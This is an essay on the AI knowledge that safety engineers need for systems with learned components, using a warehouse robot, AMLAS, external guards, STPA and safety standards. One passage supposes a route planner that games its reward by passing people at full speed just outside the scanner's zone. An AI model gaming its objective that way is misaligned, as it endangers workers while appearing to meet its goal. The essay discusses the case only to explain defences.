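Before any of this helps the warehouse, the safety engineer needs answers from the company that built the person detector. Borg and colleagues describe their network as having 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, but a safety engineer can't use that information. The following questions are more useful.

The engineer can ask where the images came from and who labelled them. If they were taken in bright shops with the camera at head height, the engineer can ask for images from this warehouse or restrict the robot's speed where conditions differ. How the images were labelled matters too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

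Other industrial vision projects give an idea of how the miss rate might change with distance, posture, light and obstruction. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) describes a system that detects pallets rather than people. It mistook dark shelves and shadows for pallet holes at a distance and struggled with glare and partly hidden objects. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) reports results by distance, using data from the site itself, which is the form a safety engineer needs.

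The answer can set the robot's speed. A robot that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a travels

d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops from speed v. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs about 1.9 metres. If the detector finds people leaning out from a shelf, above the laser scanner's plane, reliably only within 1 metre, the robot may do no more than 1 metre per second near the shelves. Otherwise it needs another sensor.

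Reading a test report requires knowing what it counts as an error. Developers usually score the box a model draws around an object by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover together. Borg and colleagues counted any score below 0.5 as a false detection. In one of their images, the model found the pedestrian but drew too small a box, which scored 0.3 and so counted as a false positive, although braking would have been correct. A reader who takes the false positive rate for the rate of needless stops will therefore misjudge the system. The team concluded that evaluating object detection is unintuitive and that their own staff needed training in it.

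The work also requires knowing what will change after a model is delivered. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that developers may have to compress a model to fit a vehicle's small computer. Compression stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can make it perform worse. A test report for the uncompressed model then describes a different component from the one in the vehicle.

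The engineer can also ask whether the detector relies on vests, whether its novelty detector has any feature that would expose a scooter, or whether more data would reduce the remaining misses, but the replies are hard to judge. If the developer says, "We examined the network and found no shortcuts," only a specialist can tell whether the examination could have found one. An engineer without a specialist can still treat the answer as unknown and design for the worse case, which makes the robot slower.

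### How AMLAS turns the answers into evidence

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns answers given in a meeting into a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues published the first version in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account in 2025. Each of the method's six stages produces documents and a section of the argument explaining what those documents prove. Borg and colleagues, who applied it independently, count 34 pieces of evidence.

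The first stage sets the scope and defines what the component must achieve, in terms that don't mention machine learning. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must obey stop signs. Its detector has to find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of images, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins and colleagues say that safeguards with no learned parts, which are considered at this stage, may reduce the burden on the learned component. The warehouse's laser scanner could therefore justify a less demanding target for the person detector, provided the same dust or darkness doesn't cause both to fail.

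The second stage translates these demands into quantities that developers can measure. For the stop signs, developers must show a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines misses, false detections and the placement of boxes, across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. A system could reach this combined score and still fail one of the three original demands, so Paterson and colleagues require a justification that meeting the score also meets the demands. Checking that justification is probably the hardest task in the process for somebody with only a working knowledge of AI.

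The third area is data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Each of these properties becomes a specific requirement. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car was to drive in Britain, so somebody had to remove the signs that Britain doesn't use. The developers get one set of data for training and another for their own tests, but they can't access a third set until the end. Borg and colleagues divided eight computer-generated pedestrians among these sets. They used three adults for training and kept back a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final check.

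In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models, record their decisions and choose a model. Several candidates may meet the requirements with different balances of misses and false alarms. Borg and colleagues set their confidence threshold at 0.448 because it gave about one false detection per thousand images. Choosing a threshold for its false alarm rate also determines the miss rate, so it is a safety decision even if it looks like tuning. Borg and colleagues warn that the formula for choosing the best model contains such trade-offs and that the whole team must agree on it.

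People who did not build the model carry out the fifth stage, verification. They look for realistic conditions that could make it fail, such as fog combined with low light and a half-hidden sign. One technique adds artificial fog until the model fails its requirement, and the engineers compare that level with the worst fog they expect on the road. The final stage tests the model on its actual hardware and within the whole system. Borg and colleagues had 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle, and chose 25 that included every pair of conditions at least once. This is efficient, but it could miss a failure that needs three particular conditions together.

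Monitoring continues after a system enters service and can show that the original hazard analysis was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues report that an AI system already in clinical use for diagnosing prostate cancer produced a hazard that nobody had listed. The system correctly classified a case as cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

The method makes gaps visible, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics for a model and how to justify the criteria for data. Independent experience with the method is encouraging but limited. Borg and colleagues covered only clear daytime weather on an otherwise empty rural road with at most one pedestrian, and still produced a large safety case. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that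 learn by trial and error, where data and training are harder to separate because the reward affects which situations the system explores. It doesn't focus mainly on large language models, so the warehouse's assistant would need a different argument.

Hawkins and colleagues expect users of AMLAS to have a basic understanding of machine learning, but they don't say how much each task requires. The levels below are a judgement based on what each task involves.

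### Knowledge by task

| Task | What the person must know | Level |
|---|---|---|
| List the detector's misses in the hazard analysis | Learned components make errors that no repair fully removes | General |
| Report near misses and odd behaviour on site | What the robot normally does, and that its log can miss a close call | General |
| Define the operational domain | Which conditions change the model's error rate | Working |
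| Divide the safety requirement between detector and scanner | How misses per image become risk per encounter | Working |
| Judge a supplier's test report | Where the data came from, how the scores work, which cases an average hides | Working |
| Set the confidence threshold | The costs of misses and needless stops, and whether calibration holds in each area | Working, with measurements from a specialist |
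| Decide what the robot does after a novelty alarm | How often the alarm fails, and which response is safe | Working |
| Limit what a language model may do | How invention, agreement and prompt injection arise | Working |
| Accept a model update | Which tests to repeat, and what change in the results matters | Working, with a specialist if results shift |
| Repair poor calibration | How to fit confidence to data that match conditions in service | Specialist |
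| Find spurious cues | How to alter images, examine the network and retrain it | Specialist |
| Build and test a novelty detector | What the network represents and what it leaves out | Specialist |
| Test resistance to attack | How to generate adversarial inputs | Specialist |

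## The case for controlling AI from outside

Every task in the table that needs a specialist involves examining or changing the model itself. The warehouse robot's laser scanner stops the wheels without any of that work, and would still do so if the supplier replaced the detector's network. People who think engineers don't need deep AI expertise want as much of the protection as possible to work independently of the model, as the scanner does.

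In an October 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should stop trying to align AI models, meaning to make the models themselves behave as intended, and should instead build systems that use AI safely. They take this distinction from Winther and Fredriksen's *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI* (2025), which points out that an AI controlling a system with serious safety risks does not necessarily have to be safe itself.

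### Why not fix the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that trusting any critical component takes more than testing. Somebody also has to know how the component works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Nobody knows this about a large neural network, so confidence in the system must come from other parts, which people do understand.

Even AI specialists can't tell how a model will fail by inspecting its parameters. This is a problem for the case for deep expertise, and a reason to put the effort into controls outside the model instead.

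Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that developers can repair a language model well enough. They call everything such a model produces a "hallucination", because good and bad answers come from the same process, and further training only suppresses the harmful and useless ones. They expect the suppression to be imperfect because the defects are very numerous and each is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a million defects and each spoils one answer in 100 million, so that together they spoil about one in 100. Fixing a thousand of them would remove only 0.1% of the bad answers. Real defects are not all equally rare, so the first repairs will remove more bad answers than this, but later ones will remove fewer and fewer.

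In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national frameworks for AI safety and found no mention of guards or layered defences. They compared the frameworks' approach to a fox guarding a henhouse, because it relied on adjusting the model and on weak forms of assurance such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

### How a guard works

In *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University, Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025) teach students to treat a model as an unreliable component and make the system safe despite its mistakes. One of their examples is a smart toaster with a thermal fuse that cuts the power when the toaster gets too hot, regardless of the software's output.

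Cutting the power is not safe for every machine. A drone would fall, so it needs something to take over. Suppose a drone inspects a quarry and must never leave it. (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also uses this kind of virtual boundary, called a geofence, as an example.) An untrusted learned planner flies the drone and chooses the route that gives the best pictures.

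A separate program, the guard, reads the drone's position and speed from instruments that the planner can't alter. Many times a second, it calculates whether the drone could still stop before the boundary. If it could, the guard passes the planner's commands to the motors. Otherwise, the guard disconnects the planner and switches to a plain fallback autopilot that brakes, hovers and flies the drone home. If the drone has a top speed of 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the guard must switch 45 metres from the boundary.

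The engineers need to know how fast the drone can fly, how hard it can brake and how long the switch takes, none of which describes the planner. They also need to know which commands the planner can send and how those commands reach the motors, so that none can bypass the guard. They then assume that the planner will send the worst possible command at the worst possible moment.

This works because checking can be much easier than choosing. Finding a good inspection route is hard, but calculating whether the drone can stop in time takes a short program that engineers can verify in the usual way. If the instruments, guard and fallback work, the drone stays in the quarry no matter how bad the planner is. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a highly assured guard makes the system safer and also gives people better grounds for believing it is safe. They think adding a second, independently developed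 planner and comparing the two increases confidence less, because nobody can assume the planners fail independently.

However, a guard protects only against the hazards its designers anticipated. The geofence would not stop the drone from hitting a crane inside the quarry. Designers would have to anticipate that collision and add another check to prevent it.

### Older designs

The arrangement is older than today's AI. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It let engineers run new, complicated control software on a working machine, with a simple, well-understood controller ready to take over. In aviation, this approach is called runtime assurance. ASTM International published a standard for it in 2017, F3269-17, which covers unmanned aircraft containing complex functions.

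Simplex dealt with faults in conventional control software. The same design can guard against failures in a learned component because it works regardless of why the complicated controller fails. The Therac-20's interlocks likewise blocked overdoses from a software error that nobody had found.

Some guards monitor the state of a whole plant. Bloomfield and Rushby call the region of operation in which a system stays safe its "viability domain", and note that a few approximate measurements from outside can show whether the system is still in it. A vet can learn a good deal about an animal from its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Likewise, a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a reactor core. Whoever sets the limits must know the reactor extremely well, but the pressure at which a vessel becomes dangerous is the same whether a person,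 a conventional program or a neural network is running the plant.

### Leveson and the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents with Turner, provides much of the theory behind this view. In her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that safety is a property of a system and not of its components, because parts that work reliably can still cause an accident together, and an unreliable part may never cause one.

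If a fire alarm goes off in the warehouse and workers hurry towards the exit, a robot surrounded by people could stop and block the exit. This could happen even if its detector, route planner and scanner all met their specifications. A more accurate detector would not solve the problem, because it would make the robot stop more reliably when people are nearby.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, describes a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. Safety problems arise when control is lost somewhere in this structure, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) summarises the model. Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies the model in four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they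 draw the control structure, showing who or what can give each command and what feedback they receive. Then they identify when each command would be unsafe. Leveson calls a command given in those circumstances an unsafe control action. Finally, they work out why a controller might take such an action.

Analysts can find the unsafe control actions without knowing what is inside a controller, because they put the same four questions to every command. For the route planner's command to slow down, the answers might be:

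| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | The robot keeps its speed as a worker steps out from behind a rack |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The robot brakes on a bend and its tall load topples onto someone |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot starts to slow when it is already too close to stop |
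| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot speeds up while a worker is still kneeling in its path |

The toppling load is a useful finding because it reveals a hazard in the safety controller as well as in the planner. The controller can also topple the load by stopping the wheels, so the engineers may have to limit the height of loads or the speed on bends.

Each row leads to a requirement that doesn't mention neural networks. For example, the robot might have to stay slow until its path has been clear for three seconds, which a simple timer could enforce. *Why failure-based thinking is not enough for AI safety* argues that questions of this kind reveal a different category of risk from "what if the model hallucinates?"

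In the last step, the analysts do have to consider the AI itself. If the planner speeds up too soon, it may be because the detector lost track of the kneeling worker. General AI knowledge is enough to identify this possible cause, but deciding whether three seconds is long enough requires measuring how long the detector typically loses track of people.

Several groups have taken up STPA for AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it in *From Silos to Systems* because existing analyses tend to examine training data or a model in isolation. They argue that this misses hazards from interactions between components and from the way a company develops its systems. SEI (2026) presented the method in a webcast for organisations whose systems include AI. This interest shows that practitioners find the method usable on AI systems, but not whether it finds more of the hazards than other methods.

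### Snover's category error

After attending a STAMP workshop at MIT, Jeffrey Snover, a retired Technical Fellow of Microsoft and Google, put Leveson's point more bluntly in a March 2026 blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*. He argues that AI is a component and that only systems can be safe or unsafe, so it makes no sense to ask whether an AI is safe.

He compares a model to a hard disk. A disk has an error rate and an expected life, but those figures don't make it safe or unsafe. A hospital that keeps its patient records on a single disk has an unsafe system. Copying the records to several distant data centres may make the system safe, even with the same disks, but if the data centres are all in Miami, one hurricane can destroy every copy.

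Another example is the app in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that reports only whether something is a hot dog. Snover considers that system safe however clever the model inside it is, because it allows only two outputs and neither can hurt anyone. The same model would be part of a very different system if it were used to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor supervising. Restricting what a model can do is therefore a safety control that an engineer can design without knowing how the model works.

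Snover's four-step method is more demanding than his slogan. He says engineers should understand their components' flaws, decide whether those flaws matter in the application, detect them, and have a way to limit the damage. He calls the first step the hardest because AI models, unlike disks, don't come with data sheets. He wants AI researchers to turn vague concerns into failure rates and thresholds that engineers can design around.

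Snover says that AI has "specific, knowable failure characteristics", but also that engineers will receive components with unknown failure modes. Until the data sheets exist, someone on the project has to measure the flaws that matter, or the engineers have to design for the worst possible flaws. Snover's argument is a good reason to start with the system, but it doesn't show that engineers can ignore the component.

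### Why knowledge of the domain may matter more

Supporters can argue that engineers can do a lot without AI expertise, and even that knowledge of the application and of safety engineering matters more.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might cause, quantify them and work out how dependable the system must be. Engineers can't get that figure by studying the model, because it depends on where the system will be used. A detector that misses one person in 100 might be acceptable in a warehouse where a laser scanner backs it up, but intolerable on a public road.

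Hazard analysis also depends on knowing the application. Bloomfield and Rushby trace much of the trouble behind aircraft accidents to this step. In 2024 they exempted only one AI safety proposal from their criticism, "Guaranteed Safe AI", which aims to verify an AI system's behaviour against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. Even this proposal covers only three of the eight steps in their account of safety engineering, and hazard analysis is not one of them. For example, a proof that the robot always stops near people will not prevent it from blocking a fire exit if nobody has identified that hazard.

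Domain knowledge also lasts longer. The robot's braking distance and the places where workers kneel change much less often than suppliers' models do.

Regulators and their advisers partly agree. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the whole system before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component. Bloomfield gave Adelard as one of his affiliations in 2024, so this isn't independent support. Havtil, which regulates safety on Norway's offshore installations, has told companies that its existing requirements for managing risks and safety barriers apply to AI, according to its *Weak risk management of AI in high hazard industry*.

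Adelard and Havtil both still treat AI knowledge as necessary. Adelard warns that human operators may have to recognise an AI's characteristic faults as they emerge, which takes more than knowledge of the plant. Havtil expects companies to address the gap in competence between technology developers and safety experts.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI engineers often don't know the principles of dependable design, while engineers of critical systems generally do, though they may not have applied them to systems that are mostly AI. They cite no survey, and they come from critical systems themselves. Koopman made much the same complaint about AI developers, so their claim about AI engineers is plausible, but it doesn't show that safety engineers have little to learn about AI.

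### What its supporters concede

The quarry drone's guard doesn't need AI because satellite navigation gives it the drone's position. No comparable instrument can determine whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception is difficult without AI, so a guard that depends on perception may have to use AI as well.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any system that interacts with its surroundings needs a model of them to work out what to do. In a self-driving car, a learned perception system builds that model, and they hold that nobody can assure the model's accuracy. If the model omits a pedestrian, a guard that checks the car's planned path against the same model will approve a path straight through that pedestrian.

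Their answer is a guard whose AI differs from the AI it monitors and is demonstrably more reliable. They list such guards among the things that need investment in research, so engineers can't simply buy one. Showing that a learned guard is more reliable also requires testing by a specialist, so AI expertise is necessary again. The guard usually has a narrower job than the system it monitors, though, which should make the testing easier.

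The warehouse robot avoids this problem because its scanner only has to detect that something is there. But the robot stops for an empty box as readily as for a person. Unnecessary stops are tolerable in a warehouse, but a car that braked hard for every plastic bag on a motorway would cause accidents.

Some AI outputs are hard to guard because it is hard to specify a correct one. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check certain solutions that only AI could produce. For example, a short program could confirm that an AI-generated rota never puts a worker in two places at once. Engineers can also run the AI several times with slightly different inputs. If a loan decision changes when only the applicant's name changes, they have found a bias without knowing the right decision. But people can't write a test in advance for much of the work they do at a computer, such as research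 or correspondence, even though they recognise good work when they see it.

A guard that only looks for errors will miss harm from a model that is working correctly, such as when it gives someone accurate instructions for making a biological weapon.

Snover admits that the last two steps of his method are incomplete. Engineers can predict many disk failures, but they have no comparable way to tell when a model is about to make something up. They are also still working out how a system should keep running, with reduced functions, after its AI fails.

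An engineer also needs somewhere to attach the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby want suppliers to provide interfaces through which the people responsible for the risk can connect their own checks and see the evidence for safety. The quarry drone's guard works because it sits between the planner and the motors. If the manufacturer sells the two as a sealed unit, an engineer cannot fit a guard, however much they know about drones and quarries.

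## The case for placing the knowledge in a team

Dozens of people at several companies work on a warehouse robot, but both cases so far are about whether a single engineer needs to understand the AI. On the team view, each task that requires AI knowledge needs someone on the project who can do it and whose colleagues listen to them.

Supporters of the team view want to treat the robot's people detector like its battery. A safety engineer isn't expected to design the battery, but knows enough to ask the battery engineer when it could catch fire and to follow the answer. Relying on specialists is also cheaper. A company with forty safety engineers can probably hire two machine learning specialists, but it can't send all forty engineers back to university.

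### Two communities

The battery comparison works only if the two people understand each other. The National Academies committee doubts that safety engineers and machine learning researchers do, and its report presents the divide between them as the most important finding.

Machine learning researchers and safety engineers differ in their everyday work. According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers have focused on how well a component performs in isolation. They don't generally model the whole system, write a formal specification or go through the ways each part could fail, all of which are routine for safety engineers. Safety standards also call for components whose behaviour people can interpret and trace, and machine learning researchers are still working out how to build them.

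The two groups also treat data differently. Many machine learning projects use data collected for another purpose, and the researchers value models that work in many environments. A safety engineer wants to define the environment first and then decide what the data must cover. If a developer said that a people detector "works anywhere", a safety engineer would suspect that nobody had defined its operational domain.

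Safety engineers and AI developers can misunderstand each other even when they exchange plain numbers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) discusses the safety integrity levels that many standards use, which run from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A level 4 safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Models for common classification tasks get between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases wrong. If a safety engineer writes "level 4" beside the people detector and the developer replies "99.9% accurate", they may believe they agree, although the developer's figure allows at least ten times as many failures.

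The two can't easily settle the matter by comparing figures, either. Adler and Klaes point out that the standards apply these failure probabilities only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe development methods without specifying how effective those methods must be, so a developer has no figure to match.

According to the committee, machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, while safety engineers are sceptical of AI models, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. This is expert judgement, not measurement, and it reflects the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It covers physical systems such as vehicles and robots, not chatbots. The committee also mentions exceptions, such as work on detecting anomalies in cars and conferences on robot learning where the two groups already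 meet.

### A new discipline

In its research agenda, the National Academies committee proposes a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and safety engineering. Machine learning researchers would take a broader view of the system, and safety engineers would accept what is distinctive about machine learning.

One item on that agenda shows why neither group could do the work alone. The committee wants shared data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then train a model to keep the risk below a tolerable level for every plausible mix of scenarios. In symbols, the risk per encounter might be

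R = Σ qₛ eₛ hₛ

where qₛ is the share of encounters that belong to scenario s, eₛ is the detector's miss rate in that scenario, and hₛ is the harm when it misses.

The earlier invented miss rates were 1% for standing people and 20% for kneeling ones. If missing a standing person counts as 1 unit of harm and missing a kneeling person as 10, R is about 0.05 on an ordinary day, when 2% of people are kneeling, and about 0.61 during the night-time stock count, when 30% are. If the tolerable level is 0.1, the detector is acceptable on an ordinary day but far from acceptable during the count. To be acceptable in both cases, it could miss no more than about 3% of kneeling people.

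The safety engineer can supply the harm figures and the tolerable level, and the warehouse manager knows about the stock count. Only a specialist can say whether 3% is achievable. If it isn't, the team can keep the robots parked during the count.

The National Academies committee says, however, that safety engineers must themselves understand how machine learning systems fail and develop new methods to detect and reduce those failures. For example, it suggests adding radar or lidar that performs well when camera-based recognition fails, which requires someone to know when that recognition fails. It also suggests relying on a component's own estimate of its uncertainty, which only helps if the estimate is trustworthy. Safety engineers need a working knowledge of machine learning to apply either suggestion, but they don't need to train a model.

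The committee also wants graduate courses that combine machine learning design with system safety, security and human-machine cooperation, so in the long run it wants some people to know both fields well. Its position is close to the team view, but it expects the team's safety engineers to have more than a general knowledge of machine learning.

### People who can translate

Some safety engineers who work on autonomous systems argue that the field lacks people who can translate between safety engineering and AI safety research, because each side misjudges the other's methods. Many safety engineers underestimate how new AI's problems are and assume that existing methods will carry over, and some don't accept that AI poses a serious risk. Many AI safety researchers rightly doubt that the methods carry over unchanged, but sometimes also reject safety cases, independent challenge and safety engineering's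 other methods entirely.

Sometimes the two fields have different names for the same fault. Suppose the robot's developers train its route planner by rewarding quick deliveries and penalising every stop that the laser scanner triggers. The planner might learn to pass people at full speed just outside the scanner's zone. An AI researcher would call this specification gaming (achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose), and a safety engineer would call it an incomplete requirement. The researcher might change the reward and retrain the planner, while the safety engineer might impose a speed limit near people. Someone who knows both fields would see that both remedies address the same problem, and that the speed limit could be in place much sooner.

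The fields also use the same words for different things. When a developer says, "We validated the detector," they may mean that they compared several versions on images held back from training and kept the best one. To a systems engineer, validation means establishing that the system meets its users' needs where they will use it. The engineer could therefore, in good faith, wrongly record the detector as validated in the safety case.

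This argument comes from people's experience at work, so it can't show how many projects have the problem. But it matches the committee's account and the complaints about AI developers made by Koopman and by Bloomfield and Rushby.

If a project relies on one translator who knows both fields, nobody else can tell when that person gets something wrong. It is safer for the developers and the safety engineers to each know a little of the other's subject, as Koopman recommended, so that someone else can notice a bad translation.

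### What the rules ask of each role

Standards usually define competence by a person's task, which supports placing AI knowledge in a team. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on electrical or programmable equipment working correctly. Its 2010 edition requires an organisation to ensure that everyone with a safety responsibility is competent for their particular duties. The organisation must consider the consequences of a failure, the novelty of the design, and whether the person's engineering knowledge suits the technology. The more novel the design, the more carefully the organisation must specify the competence required.

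IEC 61508 is not binding by itself, but contracts and regulators often require it. It does not specify a required level of AI knowledge. A reasonable interpretation for the warehouse robot is that whoever retrains the detector needs specialist knowledge, whoever accepts its test report needs working knowledge, and the technician who wires up the laser scanner needs hardly any.

More specific guidance followed in January 2024 with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually known as TR 5469, which is for engineers, architects and safety managers. It is a technical report, a type of document that offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko.

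The section headings in ISO/IEC's draft of September 2023 indicate what a reader would need to know, although none mentions competence. One section relates the distribution of the data to the hazard analysis, which takes working knowledge. Others deal with robust learning and model compression, which are jobs for a specialist. An annex covers how far the techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 apply to AI. To use it, a team needs people who know those techniques and people who know AI.

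TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on Part 1, lists AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A guard with no learned parts, such as the warehouse's laser scanner, is therefore in scope, so engineers who control AI from outside will have to read the document too. DIN says it is for use with existing functional safety standards, so the competence rules in IEC 61508 would presumably still apply. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC's comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

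ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for the car industry in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses when an industry needs a document sooner than a full standard could be ready, and it binds a supplier only if a contract or a regulator requires it. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, already requires companies to make sure that people have enough skill for the safety tasks they are given. A company that follows both would probably need specialists to develop the model and people with working knowledge of AI to connect the model's evidence to the rest of the safety case.

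The EU's AI Act is binding on companies within its scope. These include providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Article 4, as the EU adopted it in 2024, required both to take measures so that staff who deal with AI have enough "AI literacy" for their role. For most staff, this means general knowledge.

The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. Once those duties apply, Article 14 will require providers to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 will require deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This amounts to working knowledge of one particular system,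 so a bank could comply without employing anyone able to retrain the model.

Authority matters because a specialist whom managers can ignore does little for safety. US bank regulators addressed this in 2011 guidance on banks' mathematical models. They wanted banks to subject each model to "effective challenge" by people who are objective, understand its limits and have enough influence to get it changed. They also wanted people other than the model's builders to validate it.

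Researchers who experiment on people must show that they have completed a course on protecting their subjects, and a review board must approve their plans. The National Academies would like a similar degree of planning and oversight for groups that want to deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems. They also want government officials to learn enough to be a "smart customer" of the industry they regulate.

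### When nobody combines the knowledge

A project can employ everyone the rules call for and still miss a hazard because each person knows only part of it. Suppose the detector's developer knows that it misses people in dusty air, the scanner's supplier knows that dust shortens the scanner's range, and the warehouse manager knows that the loading bay fills with dust every afternoon when the lorries arrive. None of them has reason to be alarmed by what they know, but together these facts mean that both protections get worse at the same time, in a place where people are working.

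*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports gaps of this kind, based on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about how software engineers and data scientists work together. Problems tended to arise where the two groups' work met, in agreeing requirements, supplying training data and building the model into the product. Customers and product teams often expected things no model could deliver. Data scientists received data without a proper explanation of what it meant. In some projects, it was unclear who should test the whole product.

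Most of these were ordinary commercial products, and interviews can show what goes wrong but not how often. Safety-critical projects have more formal handovers, so they may do better. However, a later review by Nahar and colleagues (2023) suggests that the complaints are widespread. It pooled 50 studies that together consulted more than 4,700 practitioners, and it also found that people had difficulty working in teams that mix disciplines. If the National Academies are right, safety engineers and machine learning researchers have less in common than software engineers and data scientists, who share, among other things, a habit of writing code.

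Supporters of deep expertise can argue from this evidence that an engineer who understood the detector, the scanner and the warehouse would have noticed the dust problem without a meeting. But AI expertise would have supplied only one of the facts, and a safety engineer with a doctorate in machine learning would still have had to ask the manager about the dust in the loading bay. So somebody must have the job of combining what people know, but it doesn't follow that this person should know the most about AI.

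### Writing the assumptions down

A partial answer is to make people record what their part of the system depends on. Adler and Klaes propose building the safety argument in modules, one per company. Each component supplier makes a claim about its component. The robot's manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and the company operating the robot makes the same claim for its actual use of the system. Each claim holds only under stated assumptions, and each company builds on its suppliers' arguments.

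They give the example of a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier might claim that the report is always correct unless the input fails in particular ways. The manufacturer then has to check that condition against what the input's supplier has promised. Some assumptions can't be passed on to another component. If the component uses an infrared camera, one such assumption is that a worker is warm and that the camera can detect the warmth through their clothes. No other component can ensure this, so it may become a restriction on what people can wear in that area. Neither the machine learning specialist nor the site manager needs to know both how the camera works and what the dress code is.

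In the warehouse, the suppliers of the detector and the scanner would each have to state how much dust their product tolerates. When the manufacturer combined the two arguments, dust would appear in both, and the operator would receive a limit to compare with conditions in the loading bay.

Adler and Klaes contrast this with the usual way of checking compliance with a standard. An auditor can confirm that a company has produced every document the standard requires, but the reasoning that connects those documents to safety remains implicit. This was tolerable while safety functions were simple, but it becomes a problem when they depend on judging a complicated situation, because the standard's writers may have assumed something that is no longer true. In a more elaborate version of the proposal, the written argument links to the hazard analysis, the system's design and the models of how faults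 spread, so a reader can see where each assumption came from and judge whether any are missing.

The proposal has had only limited testing. Adler and Klaes discussed it at a workshop with people from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees. A workshop can show whether experts find the idea workable, but not whether it uncovers more hazards. AMLAS has had more practical use, though Borg and colleagues applied it as one project team rather than across several suppliers.

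Writing down assumptions also helps only with those somebody thinks of. Adler and Klaes say that identifying them all is hard, especially for safeguards that respond to the situation. A robot that stops when something enters its zone relies on relatively few assumptions. A robot that swerves around a worker has to predict where the worker will go and allow for what its sensors can't see, both of which require further assumptions about the site. A team that divides its knowledge among several companies has an extra reason to choose simple safeguards, because there are fewer assumptions to hand over or forget.

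Someone still has to read the modules side by side. The detector's supplier may write "reduced image contrast" where the scanner's supplier writes "airborne particles", and software that matches wording could treat these as separate limits. A safety engineer with working knowledge of AI has a good chance of recognising that both describe the dust in the loading bay in the afternoon. The engineer also needs the authority to keep the robots out of the bay until the dust clears.

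## Whether a safeguard can be designed without knowing how the AI fails

An engineer can decide to keep robots out of a dusty loading bay only after somebody has found out how dust affects the detector. It would be simpler to measure how often the detector misses something and leave the causes to the supplier. If the measured rate were trustworthy, the engineer could use it to work out how much protection the laser scanner must add.

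### How far testing can go

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the required operating time T is about three billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots running continuously would need 34 years to reach it, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The supplier also could not change the software during the test, because results for one version don't automatically carry over to the next.

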